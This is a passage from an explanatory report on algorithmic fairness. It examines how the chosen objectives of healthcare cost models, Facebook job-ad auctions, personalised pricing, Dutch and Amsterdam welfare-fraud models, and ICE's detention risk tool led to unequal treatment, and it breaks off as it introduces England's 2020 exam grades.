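Isley and colleagues also question the usual view that prejudice in Amazon's past hiring explains how its recruiting tool treated women. A model may penalise a phrase such as "women's chess club" even when it learns from fair ratings, if its inputs omit something relevant to the job that varies with gender. Swapping the gendered words would reveal the penalty in either case. The fixed-score test can help distinguish the two explanations. Women should outperform men with the same score if the ratings were biased against women, but not if the ratings were fair and gender only stood in for the missing information.

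### If cost really is the aim

An insurer could reply that it wanted to find expensive patients, not measure illness, and that the software found them. On this view, Y* is cost, so the equation holds and nothing was mismeasured. Obermeyer and colleagues concede part of this, calling the manufacturer's choice reasonable because care management programmes exist at least partly to reduce costs.

For some purposes, spending is clearly the right target. Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, pays private Medicare Advantage plans according to how much it expects each member to cost. As Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* explains, this reduces the plans' incentive to attract healthy members and avoid sick ones. The formula has to predict spending because the payments have to cover it. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) similarly says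 that predicted spending can properly inform pricing and financial reserves, but may be the wrong basis on its own for deciding who would benefit from extra care.

Even a legitimate cost target can perpetuate past disparities. Medicare's payment formula is fitted to past spending, which was lower for groups with poorer access to care. *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025) describes research finding that changes to such formulas could reduce disparities without disrupting the overall payment system.

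For a care programme the insurer's reply is weaker. An insurer that wants to save money needs patients whose costs the programme can reduce, and these are not necessarily the patients with the highest costs. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, such programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and home help goes up. The model that predicted avoidable costs captured 21.5% of them, against 18.7% for the total-cost model, and the Black share of its top group was about 50% larger. So an insurer that cared only about money could probably have saved more, and also reduced the disparity, by choosing avoidable cost as its target.

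The organisation's reply must also match what it told other people. This software's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs. If contracts and training materials told doctors that a high score meant great need, an investigator should test the score against need, even if the finance department was satisfied with it.

If, however, every document shows that cost was the aim from the start, rejecting the patient from group B with four conditions in the worked example was not an error. The programme was meant to select people who would cost at least $3,500, and she would cost $2,800. She is still as sick as a patient from group A who got in. The dispute is then about whether saving money justifies turning her away, and more accurate predictions cannot settle it. An investigator can still supply facts such as how much the insurer saves by using this target and how much of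 that saving it would lose under another. Anti-discrimination law determines whether the saving is a sufficient reason.

### Accurate about what?

Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that a model's accuracy is measured only against the output its designers chose. If that output is a biased stand-in for the purpose, a change that reduces measured accuracy may bring decisions closer to what the organisation wanted. This is his answer to organisations, which often object that making a model fairer will make it less accurate. He gives the example of a court that releases more people with high re-arrest scores. Each release counts as a mistake if police arrest the person again, but some of these arrests may reflect where the police were looking for crime.

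The hospital data illustrate his point. The conditions model looks less accurate than the cost model if we measure costs, because the top group's share of costs falls from 16.5% to 12.1%. But it looks more accurate if we measure illness, because the group's share of chronic conditions rises from 10.5% to 14.8%.

Cofone accepts that a real trade-off between fairness and accuracy can exist under three conditions. The definition of fairness must not itself require accuracy, the output must closely track what the organisation wants to know, and the output must not be biased. He thinks software that detects skin cancer from images could meet all three if it learned from biopsy results. Melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin, so forcing the software to flag the same proportion of every group would cause missed cancers or unnecessary biopsies.

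Contrary to his account of the first condition, fairness and accuracy can conflict under definitions of fairness that compare error rates. One such definition requires the software to catch the same proportion of true cases in each group. Coots and colleagues show what this rule could do in lung cancer screening, where the recommended threshold is a 2% risk of cancer. To miss about the same share of cancers in every group, doctors would have to screen Hispanic patients from a risk of 1.1% and Black patients only from 2.3%. Some Hispanic patients would then have scans likely to do them more harm than good, and some Black patients would miss worthwhile scans.

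A fairness adjustment may not help even when an algorithm's output is biased. Cofone acknowledges that an adjustment can correct too little or too much, depending on the size of the bias, and with re-arrest nobody knows that size precisely. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) make the more modest claim that some interventions can add fairness without the trade-off that policy discussions often assume.

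The argument also doesn't settle what the purpose should be. An insurer that sincerely wants to predict spending can agree with Cofone that accuracy depends on the chosen output, and reply that cost is a reliable and unbiased output for its purposes. If it then has to admit equal proportions of each group, it will be right to complain that this reduces accuracy.

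## Test objectives that maximise clicks, revenue or profit

If an insurer wants to predict spending and does so accurately, its target variable has no error to correct. The same is true of many companies whose systems maximise clicks, revenue or profit. These systems can still treat groups unequally, because some people cost more to reach and some will accept higher prices. The clearest evidence comes from online advertising, since anyone can buy ads and see roughly who received them.

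### How an auction decides who sees a job ad

An advertiser gives the platform an ad, a target audience, a budget and a goal such as clicks. The platform then decides who in that audience sees the ad. Each time someone opens a page with space for one, the platform holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses to rank them:

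total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to click or take whatever other action the advertiser wants. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Meta's software bid for them. They do not see the individual bids, the predicted rates or the quality scores.

Suppose an employer bids $2 per click and the platform predicts that 10% of both men and women will click. Ignoring the quality score, the job ad is worth $0.20 per view to the platform. The best rival ad, from a shop that mainly wants female customers, is worth $0.25 when a woman sees it and $0.15 when a man does. The shop's ad wins every auction for a woman's view, so only men see the job ad. This happens even though the employer asked to reach both sexes, the shop has no interest in who gets the job, and the ranking formula does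 not mention sex.

Differences in predicted click rates can shrink this gap, widen it or create one where competition is equal.

| Situation | Women: job ad against rival | Men: job ad against rival | Who sees the job ad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone clicks at 10% | $0.20 against $0.25 | $0.20 against $0.15 | Men |
| Women click at 12%, men at 10% | $0.24 against $0.25 | $0.20 against $0.15 | Men |
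| Women click at 13%, men at 10% | $0.26 against $0.25 | $0.20 against $0.15 | Both |
| Equal competition, women click at 8%, men at 10% | $0.16 against $0.18 | $0.20 against $0.18 | Men |

In the second row, women are more interested in the job than men but are never shown the ad. In real auctions, rival bids change from one page view to the next, so the ad usually reaches both sexes, but more of one than the other.

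An investigator with access to the platform's logs could rerun the auctions with the same predicted click rate for everyone. Any remaining gap would come from competition or the other terms in the formula. Outsiders have to separate the causes by experiment. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) lists the factors an outside auditor has to rule out: the advertiser's targeting, the goal it selected, and outside conditions such as who was online and what other advertisers were bidding.

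### What women's attention costs

Early tests could show a gap between groups but not explain it. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, a 2014 study of Google's ads, used software to simulate male and female users. On the Times of India website, an ad headed "$200k+ Jobs - Execs Only" appeared 1,816 times to the simulated men and 311 times to the simulated women. In a rerun of the same set-up in July 2014, ads of this kind had almost disappeared, and the few that remained all went to the simulated men.

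In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) looked for the cause by running a Facebook ad in 191 countries. The ad read "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and linked to a small careers website. They aimed it at all adults and at first bid at most $0.20 per click everywhere, later raising the limit to as much as $0.60 in 29 countries where too few people had seen it. Facebook showed the ad about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. The gap was widest at ages 35 to 44, where men were shown the ad 45% more often than women, compared with 15% more often at ages 18 to 24.

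Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of the time against 0.131%), so a lack of interest doesn't seem to explain why it reached fewer women. Women were also more active than men on Facebook, so they weren't hard to find there. Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the software had learned local attitudes to women's work. The gap in the number of people reached was no larger in countries with lower female employment, less schooling for girls or a worse World Bank score for equality. This check is weaker than the others because the equality score covered only 42 of the countries.

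The remaining explanation was price. Facebook gave advertisers a suggested bid for each audience, and Lambrecht and Tucker found that it was about five cents higher for women than for men, against an average of $0.45. The premium was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44, roughly the ages at which the gap in views was largest. They also obtained data from an online retailer whose female visitors were more likely than its male visitors to add something to their baskets after clicking on an ad. A retailer like that has good reason to bid more than a careers website does to show ads to women.

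The careers website paid almost exactly the same for a click from a man as for a click from a woman, about 12 cents, even though women cost more to reach. It had set one maximum bid for both sexes, so its bills don't include the auctions that went above that maximum. Because of the higher price of reaching women, the website bought fewer views from them.

Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on price suggestive, since they tested one ad and could not observe the auctions. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran a more direct test. They bought the same Facebook ad, targeted at the same audience, with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Viewers were more than 55% male with the lowest budgets and less than 45% male with high budgets, so a low budget alone was enough to shift the ad towards men. Small employers may therefore exclude women more than large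 ones do, without either knowing.

Lambrecht and Tucker found the same pattern outside Facebook when they ran similar ads in the United States. Google's display network showed their ad 38,000 times to men and 26,817 times to women, and Twitter showed it 66,243 times to men and 52,363 times to women. The gap was much wider on Instagram, at 9,595 to 1,560. Men who saw the ad there were also about twice as likely as women to click, so predicted interest and price probably both skewed delivery towards men.

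An employer who noticed the problem might try to buy a separate campaign for women with a higher bid. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run a campaign for each sex, Facebook rejected the ad because its anti-discrimination rules barred job ads from excluding either sex. They also doubt that anyone could have foreseen the effect by reading the code, which would have shown only a program designed to keep advertisers' costs down. An investigator would also have to know what other advertisers will pay to reach each group.

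### What the platform expects people to like

Price explains why any ad with a modest budget tilts towards men, but not why some job ads go almost entirely to women. Ali and colleagues investigated this by holding the budget and target audience constant and changing the ad's content. An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% male, while one about cosmetics reached an audience that was more than 90% female. The picture mattered most. When the researchers swapped the two ads' pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

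So the software was probably reacting to the picture itself. To check, Ali and colleagues aimed ads at all American adults using pictures that were 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but a program could still read the image. The ads with hidden pictures of stereotypically masculine subjects reached audiences that were about 60% male, compared with about 45% for feminine subjects. Viewers could not have caused that difference, because they could not see the pictures. Facebook must have classified the images automatically and predicted who would care about them.

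The same thing happened with job ads. Ali and colleagues advertised 11 kinds of work, each with five different pictures. They ran all the ads at once for 24 hours, with the same budget and target audience, so the ads faced the same competition. Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so they built the audience from North Carolina voter records, taking Black voters from some regions and White voters from others, and inferred race from where each ad appeared. Ads for lumber jobs went to an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% White. Ads for janitors went to one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black, and ads for supermarket cashiers reached audiences that were up to 85% female.

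The racial makeup of the audience also varied between housing ads. Some ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black and others reached one that was 51% Black, depending on the kind of home and how expensive it looked. Ali and colleagues caution that these results describe their own ads, not housing or job ads in general.

A platform could answer that more men are qualified to be lumberjacks. The 2021 audit by Imana and colleagues accounted for this by comparing pairs of jobs that need the same skills but employ different proportions of women. One pair was delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealership and a jeweller. The researchers ran ads for each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, to audiences with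 about equal numbers of men and women.

On Facebook, the ad for the company with more female staff reached a significantly more female audience in all nine trials. Differences in qualifications could not explain this, since each pair of ads targeted the same people at the same time and offered similar work. On LinkedIn, the gap was significant in only one trial of nine, and barely so. But a small gap could have gone undetected there, because the ads had far fewer views, in some cases under 400, and the researchers had to infer sex from location, which LinkedIn withheld for about a third or more of the views.

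They then repeated the Facebook trials with a different objective. The original ads used "conversion", which directs the ad to people likely to act on it. The new ones used "reach", which shows the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but stayed significant in at least two of the three trials for every type of job. An employer can apparently reduce the disparity by choosing reach, at the risk of getting fewer applicants, but cannot remove it because the platform still makes its own predictions.

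### Job ads in Europe, India and South Africa

The campaign group Global Witness posted real vacancies on Facebook in the United Kingdom without restricting them by sex. By its own figures, men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots, while women made up 95% of those who saw an ad for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw one for psychologists. Facebook replied that it tries to show people the ads that will interest them most.

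Such percentages need a baseline, because an ad's audience can be mostly male if most users are. Global Witness puts women at over 40% of Facebook's users, but they made up only 4% of the people who saw the mechanic ad. If the only cause were that women are more expensive to reach, the nursery ad should have leaned towards men too, and it did not.

In 2023 Global Witness repeated the exercise in more countries. It told Facebook only to show the ads to adults who were or had recently been in the country, and to aim for people likely to click (*New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm*, 2023). Across France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, men accounted for 90.9% of the views of the mechanic ad and women for 78.6% of the views of the preschool teacher ad, according to the news site Ekklesia. In the Netherlands 97% of the people who saw a receptionist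 ad were women.

The stereotypes did not hold everywhere. Women were only 39% of those who saw the psychologist ad in India and 45% of those who saw the pilot ad in South Africa, according to extracts from a CNN report at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It is hard to tell whether these are real exceptions without the sex ratio of Facebook users in each country. Equality regulators have since ruled against Meta in the Netherlands (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*) and in France (HRD, *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*).

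The 2025 audit by Imana and colleagues suggests that ad delivery is still skewed, more by race than by sex. They bought ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and sent them to audiences with equal numbers of Black and White people and of men and women. To measure skew, they estimated what share of an ad's views would have to move from one group to the other to match the mix of the two groups among people who normally see ads in that audience. Under Facebook's ordinary delivery, this share was above 10% in all 18 tests by race and below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests by sex.

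Meta now corrects the delivery of American housing ads under a legal settlement, and says it voluntarily applies the same system to job and credit ads. Imana and colleagues tested this by running the hair-product ad under different labels. With no label, 60–65% of the people who saw it were Black. The share fell to 43–44% when the ad was labelled as housing, close to the researchers' benchmark of 42%, but was 55–60% when it was labelled as employment or credit. The test used only three audiences and one ad, which wasn't for a job, but it gives a reason not to assume that a correction built for housing works as well for job ads.

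### How a seller turns price sensitivity into a price

A seller that maximises profit also has a reason to treat people differently, and the reason can be put in a formula. Let p be the price, c the cost of serving one more customer and q the number of people who buy at that price. Profit is then

(p − c) × q

At the best price, a tiny increase neither adds to profit nor reduces it. The seller gains a little from each of the q customers who stay, and loses the margin p − c on each customer who leaves. If q′ is the change in sales for each unit of price, a negative number, the two effects cancel when

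q + (p − c)q′ = 0

Price sensitivity, which economists call elasticity, is the percentage of sales lost when the price goes up by 1%. In symbols it is ε = −pq′/q. Putting this into the condition above gives (p − c)/p = 1/ε, and rearranging gives

p = cε/(ε − 1)

The formula works when ε is greater than 1. Below that, the seller would always gain by charging more. If an item costs $10 to supply and a customer's sensitivity is 3, the most profitable price is 10 × 3/2, or $15. For a customer with a sensitivity of 2, it is 10 × 2/1, or $20. Both customers cost the same to serve, but the second pays a third more because that customer is less sensitive to price.

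Customers may accept a higher price because they are rich, but also because they have few alternatives or don't compare them. A wheelchair user may be able to get into only one of the local shops. An older customer may let a contract renew each year without checking other offers, and a recent immigrant may find it hard to compare contracts in a new language. When such circumstances are more common in a protected group, software that learns to charge more to customers who are less sensitive to price will on average charge that group more, even if it has no data on age, disability or ethnicity.

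### Individual prices and group prices

Charging people different prices does not necessarily mean that a protected group pays more. Ali and colleagues cite research that documented price discrimination on retail websites, but such a finding does not establish which groups, if any, pay more. Suppose a seller charges careful shoppers $15 and everyone else $20, as the formula recommends.

| | Careful shoppers, at $15 | Everyone else, at $20 | Average price offered |
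| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 60% | 40% | $17.00 |
| Group B | 30% | 70% | $18.50 |

Members of group B face prices that are $1.50 higher on average, although a careful shopper gets the same price in either group. If half of each group shopped carefully, individual prices would vary just as much, but both groups would average $17.50. An objection to personalised pricing itself applies in both cases. China has rules aimed at algorithmic price differences between individual customers. A claim of discrimination against group B depends on a difference between the group averages, which exists only in the first case.

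The seller cannot observe sensitivity and has to estimate it, perhaps from a customer's past purchases or postcode. Errors in the estimate can leave some members of the group worse off. If the software predicts that people in a certain neighbourhood rarely shop around, a careful shopper who lives there may also be offered $20. If the neighbourhood is mostly of one ethnicity, the postcode works as a proxy feature for ethnicity.

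Insurance is harder to examine because customers differ in how much they cost to insure as well as in their sensitivity to price. In what insurers call price optimisation, they adjust a premium for how likely the customer is to leave as well as for expected claims. If two drivers would each cost an insurer $400 a year in claims and expenses, the formula gives a premium of $500 for a driver with a sensitivity of 5 and $600 for one with a sensitivity of 3. Comparing the average premiums of two groups would mix this $100 with any real difference in risk, so an investigator should compare people with the same expected cost. The investigator should also check the insurer's cost estimates, for the same reason that the hospital software's scores needed checking. If the estimates overstate one group's claims, an unjustified premium will look like a fair reflection of risk.

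An audit should also collect the prices the seller offered, not only the prices people paid. Customers who find $20 too much do not appear in the sales records, so a group that often refuses high prices can seem to have been treated well. Test customers who differ in one detail, like the applicant who changed her birth date, can show whether that detail affects the offer, but not how often real members of the group get the higher price.

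Personalised pricing can also favour disadvantaged people. People with little money may watch prices closely, in which case the formula gives them the lower price. If a regulator required a single price for everyone, that price would probably fall between $15 and $20, and careful shoppers would pay more than they do now. Whether a protected group gains from such a rule depends on which kind of customer is more common in that group.

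### Does a fairness test take the profit aim for granted?

A company accused under any of these headings may say that it treats everyone alike because it gives each person whatever is most profitable. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that leading definitions of fairness leave too much room for this defence. They say that these definitions allow any inequality that "merit" can justify, cover only how the algorithm treats people and not inequality outside it, and compare groups without considering inequality within each group.

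Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, shows what is wrong with merit by working through a common test. An employer wants to hire people who will add more to profit than they cost in wages. Call a candidate's contribution to profit M, write D = 1 for those the employer hires, and let A be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The test finds no discrimination if

E[M | D = 1, A = 1] = E[M | D = 1, A = 0]

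so that the people hired from each group contribute equally on average. Suppose the women whom a firm hires contribute more than the men. The firm could then make more money by hiring more women and fewer men, and the test counts its failure to do so as bias against women. What the test detects, in other words, is an employer who gives up profit. Kasy points out that even this requires a strong assumption, that the employer knows nothing about candidates except their group. With more information, the averages can differ although the last man and the last woman hired contribute the same.

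Kasy gives the example of a company that promotes the employees it expects to be most profitable. Its software passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will have to look after elderly relatives, which could limit their work outside normal hours. An economist who defines bias as a departure from profit maximisation would find no bias in this. By similar reasoning, an auditor would find bias in a university that admits minority students with slightly lower predicted marks to make up for their past exclusion.

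In the advertising evidence, the test's result depends on whose gain counts as merit. Women who saw the STEM ad clicked on it more than men did, so if merit means clicks, the test suggests that Facebook showed the ad to too few women. If merit means the platform's revenue, the same delivery could pass, because another advertiser might have paid more for the space used to show the ad to a woman. The prices of $15 and $20 would also pass, because they are the prices that maximise profit.

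Kasy goes further and claims that most definitions of fairness encode the decision-maker's interests in this way. Researchers have shown that popular definitions conflict with one another and with profit, which seems to count against his claim, but he replies that the conflicts vanish as profits approach their maximum. His reply is weaker when predictions are poor, because an employer can choose the most profitable candidates it can identify and still wrongly reject good applicants from one group more often than from another. A comparison of error rates would detect that difference, so Kasy's criticism fits tests of average contribution better than tests of error rates.

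Gary Becker argued that the profit motive can work against discrimination because prejudice costs an employer money. If many firms refuse to hire women, women's wages fall, and a firm without the prejudice can hire equally good staff for less. Software that maximises only profit would do the same, and a test for lost profit would identify the prejudiced firms. Kasy accepts that this kind of bias is worth finding because it is one cause of inequality.

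Lambrecht and Tucker explain that Becker's argument fails for ads because it depends on the excluded group being cheaper to hire. Women are more expensive to advertise to, so an employer who seeks the lowest cost per view will reach fewer of them, and competition rewards it for doing so. Pricing has a similar problem when a group pays more because it lacks alternatives. A rival could win those customers with a lower price, but only if they can find it and switch.

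Kasy would instead judge a decision by how it changes people's welfare. He compares each person's welfare with and without the job, loan or promotion, and gives more weight to gains for those who are worse off. In their slides, Abebe and Kasy (2021) also ask who has the power to pick the algorithm's objective. Under the welfare approach, an investigator could criticise a job ad that reaches only men even if every auction was as profitable as possible. This approach also requires much more evidence. The experiments on Facebook measured who saw the ads and sometimes who clicked, but nobody tracked who applied or was hired.

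## Test objectives set by governments

Public bodies seldom maximise profit, but they still have to decide which mistakes matter most. A benefits office can wrongly suspect an honest family or miss a real fraud. The weight it gives each mistake determines its threshold for suspecting fraud, and choosing those weights is a policy decision even when a programmer does it.

### How a policy becomes a cut-off

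Let p be the predicted probability that a claim is fraudulent, cFP the cost of a false alarm and cFN the cost of a missed fraud. If the office flags the claim, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)cFP. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is p × cFN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p)cFP < p × cFN

Adding p × cFP to both sides and dividing by cFP + cFN gives the rule: flag if

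p > cFP/(cFP + cFN)

If a missed fraud counts four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for investigation is a fraud probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, compared with 0.5 if they count equally. With a threshold of 0.2, about four in five of the people who only just qualify for investigation are honest.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) derives an equivalent rule for bail. The paper weighs the cost of detaining a defendant against the benefit of preventing a violent crime, and proves that the best rule on those terms is a single threshold for everyone. But a single threshold does not spread false alarms evenly across groups. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants have the following scores, and the scores are correct.

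| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimants with a risk of 0.1 | 900 | 600 |
| Claimants with a risk of 0.3 | 80 | 300 |
| Claimants with a risk of 0.6 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest people flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 8 | 40 |
| Honest people flagged at a threshold of 0.2 | 64 | 250 |
| Frauds caught at a threshold of 0.5 | 12 | 60 |
| Frauds caught at a threshold of 0.2 | 36 | 150 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches 114 more frauds and puts 266 more honest people under suspicion, of whom 210 are in group B. The lower threshold adds people with middling scores, and group B has more of them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a similar real case in Broward County, Florida, where Black defendants who did not reoffend were more than twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled risky.

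The threshold also depends on whose costs the office counts. If a missed fraud costs the treasury €4,000 and investigating an honest family takes €1,000 of staff time, the threshold is 0.2. If the investigation also costs the family €3,000 in suspended payments, a false alarm costs €4,000 in total and the threshold should be 0.5. An investigator should ask for the figures behind the threshold and check whether they include the losses of people wrongly accused.

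### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to find inaccurate and possibly fraudulent childcare benefit applications early, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines*. The model learned which claims were most likely to be false, and officials then examined those with the highest scores, as an article in the AI Incident Database explains.

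One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Dutch News (2021) reported that Amnesty's researchers found that applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores. If the threshold is 0.2, an input that raises a family's score from 0.15 to 0.25 triggers an investigation.

The authority should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014, but it still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Accounts differ on whether the model penalised foreign nationality, a second nationality or both. According to another article in the AI Incident Database, being on the authority's separate fraud blacklist raised a parent's childcare risk score, so an earlier suspicion could lead to a new one.

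The authorities falsely labelled more than 20,000 parents as fraudsters, and a disproportionate number of them had an immigration background. This total includes families whom officials picked out by other means, so it does not measure the effect of the citizenship field alone. Many parents had to repay all the benefit they had received, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty International found that officials consistently refused to explain what was wrong with the applications when parents asked.

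The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. By then the tax authority had stopped using dual nationality in the model and had deleted the data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Dutch data protection regulator called the processing of dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper" and fined the authority €2.75 million (IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). It later fined the authority €3.7 million over the blacklist (Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022)). Yet in its annual report for 2023 the regulator warned that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms (Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024)).

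### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes when it built Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city gave Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw access to the system, and they published their examination of it in June 2025. The developers had left nationality, gender and age out of the model. The first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, and men more often than women.

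The city reweighted the training examples until the gaps had nearly closed. When it tested the model on new applications, the bias had reversed and now disadvantaged Dutch nationals and women. The model also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned the project in late 2023. Deleting the citizenship field, as critics of the childcare model wanted, is therefore not enough to ensure equal treatment, and a correction that works on old records may fail on new ones.

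Even if false alarms were split equally between nationalities, they would all still fall on people who need welfare. In *La protection juridique contre la discrimination algorithmique en Europe*, a Council of Europe report of December 2025, Xenidis cites research showing that the category of "risk" in European welfare systems, and the inputs used to predict it, reflect stereotypes about people in poverty. Many anti-discrimination laws do not cover poverty, so a claimant may have to show that the model also disadvantages a protected group, such as disabled people or an ethnic minority.

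### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment in 2012 to help decide which migrants to detain while their cases were pending. Its stated purpose was to limit detention to people who might flee or endanger the public, and to make decisions more uniform. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) became the first outsiders to publish its scoring rules. They spent more than six years on requests and litigation to obtain the records. They also asked for any data that validated the choice of risk factors and weights, and received none.

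The tool added up points for danger to the public and points for flight risk, converted each total to low, medium or high, and looked up the recommendation for that combination in a table. It did not learn from data. At first it could recommend release, detention with a bond (a payment that lets the person go home until the hearing), or detention without one, or it could leave the decision to a supervisor. Over five years, ICE changed the points, the cut-offs and the table of recommendations.

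In January 2014 ICE raised a recent conviction for drug possession from 2 points to 4 and lowered the maximum score for low danger from 4 to 3. Previously, the tool would have recommended release for someone with only that conviction and a low flight risk. After the changes, it rated the same person a medium danger, and the decision went to a supervisor. ICE told its field offices that the changes would bring the tool closer to the agency's priorities and to the decisions officers were already making. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE based the changes on evidence of released people committing new crimes.

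The changes of February 2015 followed the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities, which included recent arrivals. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points to a person's flight-risk score, and 9 points were enough for a high rating. Family, a settled address, property and military service could together subtract at most 6 points, and a low rating required a total of 1 or less. Nobody who had entered this way could therefore get a low rating, however strong their ties. The tool also stopped counting a lawyer in a person's favour or past absconding against them, and it no longer recommended bond for anyone.

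The scoring of drunk driving shows how far the tool's points had moved from measuring danger. A drunk driving charge scored 7, as much as kidnapping or homicide, when the tool was used to decide whether to detain someone. But the score used to decide how secure the detention facility should be left out this extra weight and reflected the offence's ordinary severity, which was initially low. An investigator who finds two scores for the same fact should ask what each is for.

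In June 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release from its risk assessment tool, which from then on could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said ICE made the change to match an executive order from President Trump that called for an end to "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*.

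### How many people lost their release

Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, give the final decisions under the first three versions.

| Period | Cases | Detention without bond | Detention with bond | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2012 to December 2013 | 170,437 | 73.2% | 16.4% | 10.4% |
| January 2014 to February 2015 | 124,543 | 77.8% | 14.2% | 8.0% |
| February 2015 to October 2016 | 159,911 | 91.5% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

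The tool did not cause all of this increase. ICE was also arresting different people, and the law required it to detain about 18% of them whatever their score.

The June 2017 change gives better evidence because it happened overnight, so *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) could compare cases just before and just after it. The chance of release, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. But ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds and changed the flight-risk scores at the same time, and Hausman could not measure the separate effect of each change.

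ICE pointed out that officers could always override the tool. They had rejected well over half of its recommendations to release people, but almost none of its recommendations to detain them. After the change, supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. Human review can correct a biased tool, as it did to some extent in Allegheny, but at ICE it mostly pushed decisions toward detention.

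ICE also treated a low override rate as a sign that the tool worked well. In early 2017, under a new policy of enforcing the law against everyone, supervisors increasingly overrode the tool's recommendations for people who posed little danger. Koulish and Evans report that the override rate rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May. It dropped in June, after the tool stopped recommending release. By this measure the tool had improved, but nothing suggests that it had become better at predicting who would flee or commit a crime.

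The effect on low-risk people was clearest in New York. *Velesaca v. Decker* (Hellerstein, 2020), the judge's opinion in a class action against ICE's office there, sets out figures from Hausman's analysis of the data for the plaintiffs. Between January 2013 and early June 2017, the office released 348 of the 874 people whom the tool rated low on both danger and flight risk, and set bond for another 61. From then until September 2019, it released 9 of 322 and set bond for another 3. The others could ask an immigration judge for bond, but the plaintiffs said that they might wait weeks or months for a meaningful hearing, and that judges then granted bond to about 40% of detainees.

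ICE denied that it had a policy against release. It said that officers considered each case individually and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with criminal convictions or pending charges. Those figures could explain a high overall detention rate, but they are a weaker explanation for the change among people whom ICE's own tool rated low-risk.

Judge Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed, and in March 2020 he ordered the office to return to its earlier practice. The plaintiffs later said that ICE had kept using the altered tool in defiance of the order, according to ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. The parties eventually agreed to a settlement guaranteeing people arrested by the office a fair assessment for release, as Nguyen reported in the Davis Vanguard. But in 2025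 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8% (Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025)). The lawsuit constrained one office for a time and may not have ended the practice there.

Anti-discrimination law played only a small part in the case. The main claims were that ICE had broken immigration law and denied people due process, and a separate claim concerned detainees with disabilities. The tool penalised recent arrival and criminal history, which are not protected characteristics. Koulish and Evans note that almost everyone in detention was a person of colour, but this does not show whether the tool treated migrants of different races differently. Hausman could not test that because ICE's data contained no demographic information.

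### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic closed England's schools in March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams. The education secretary told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. Ofqual asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject.

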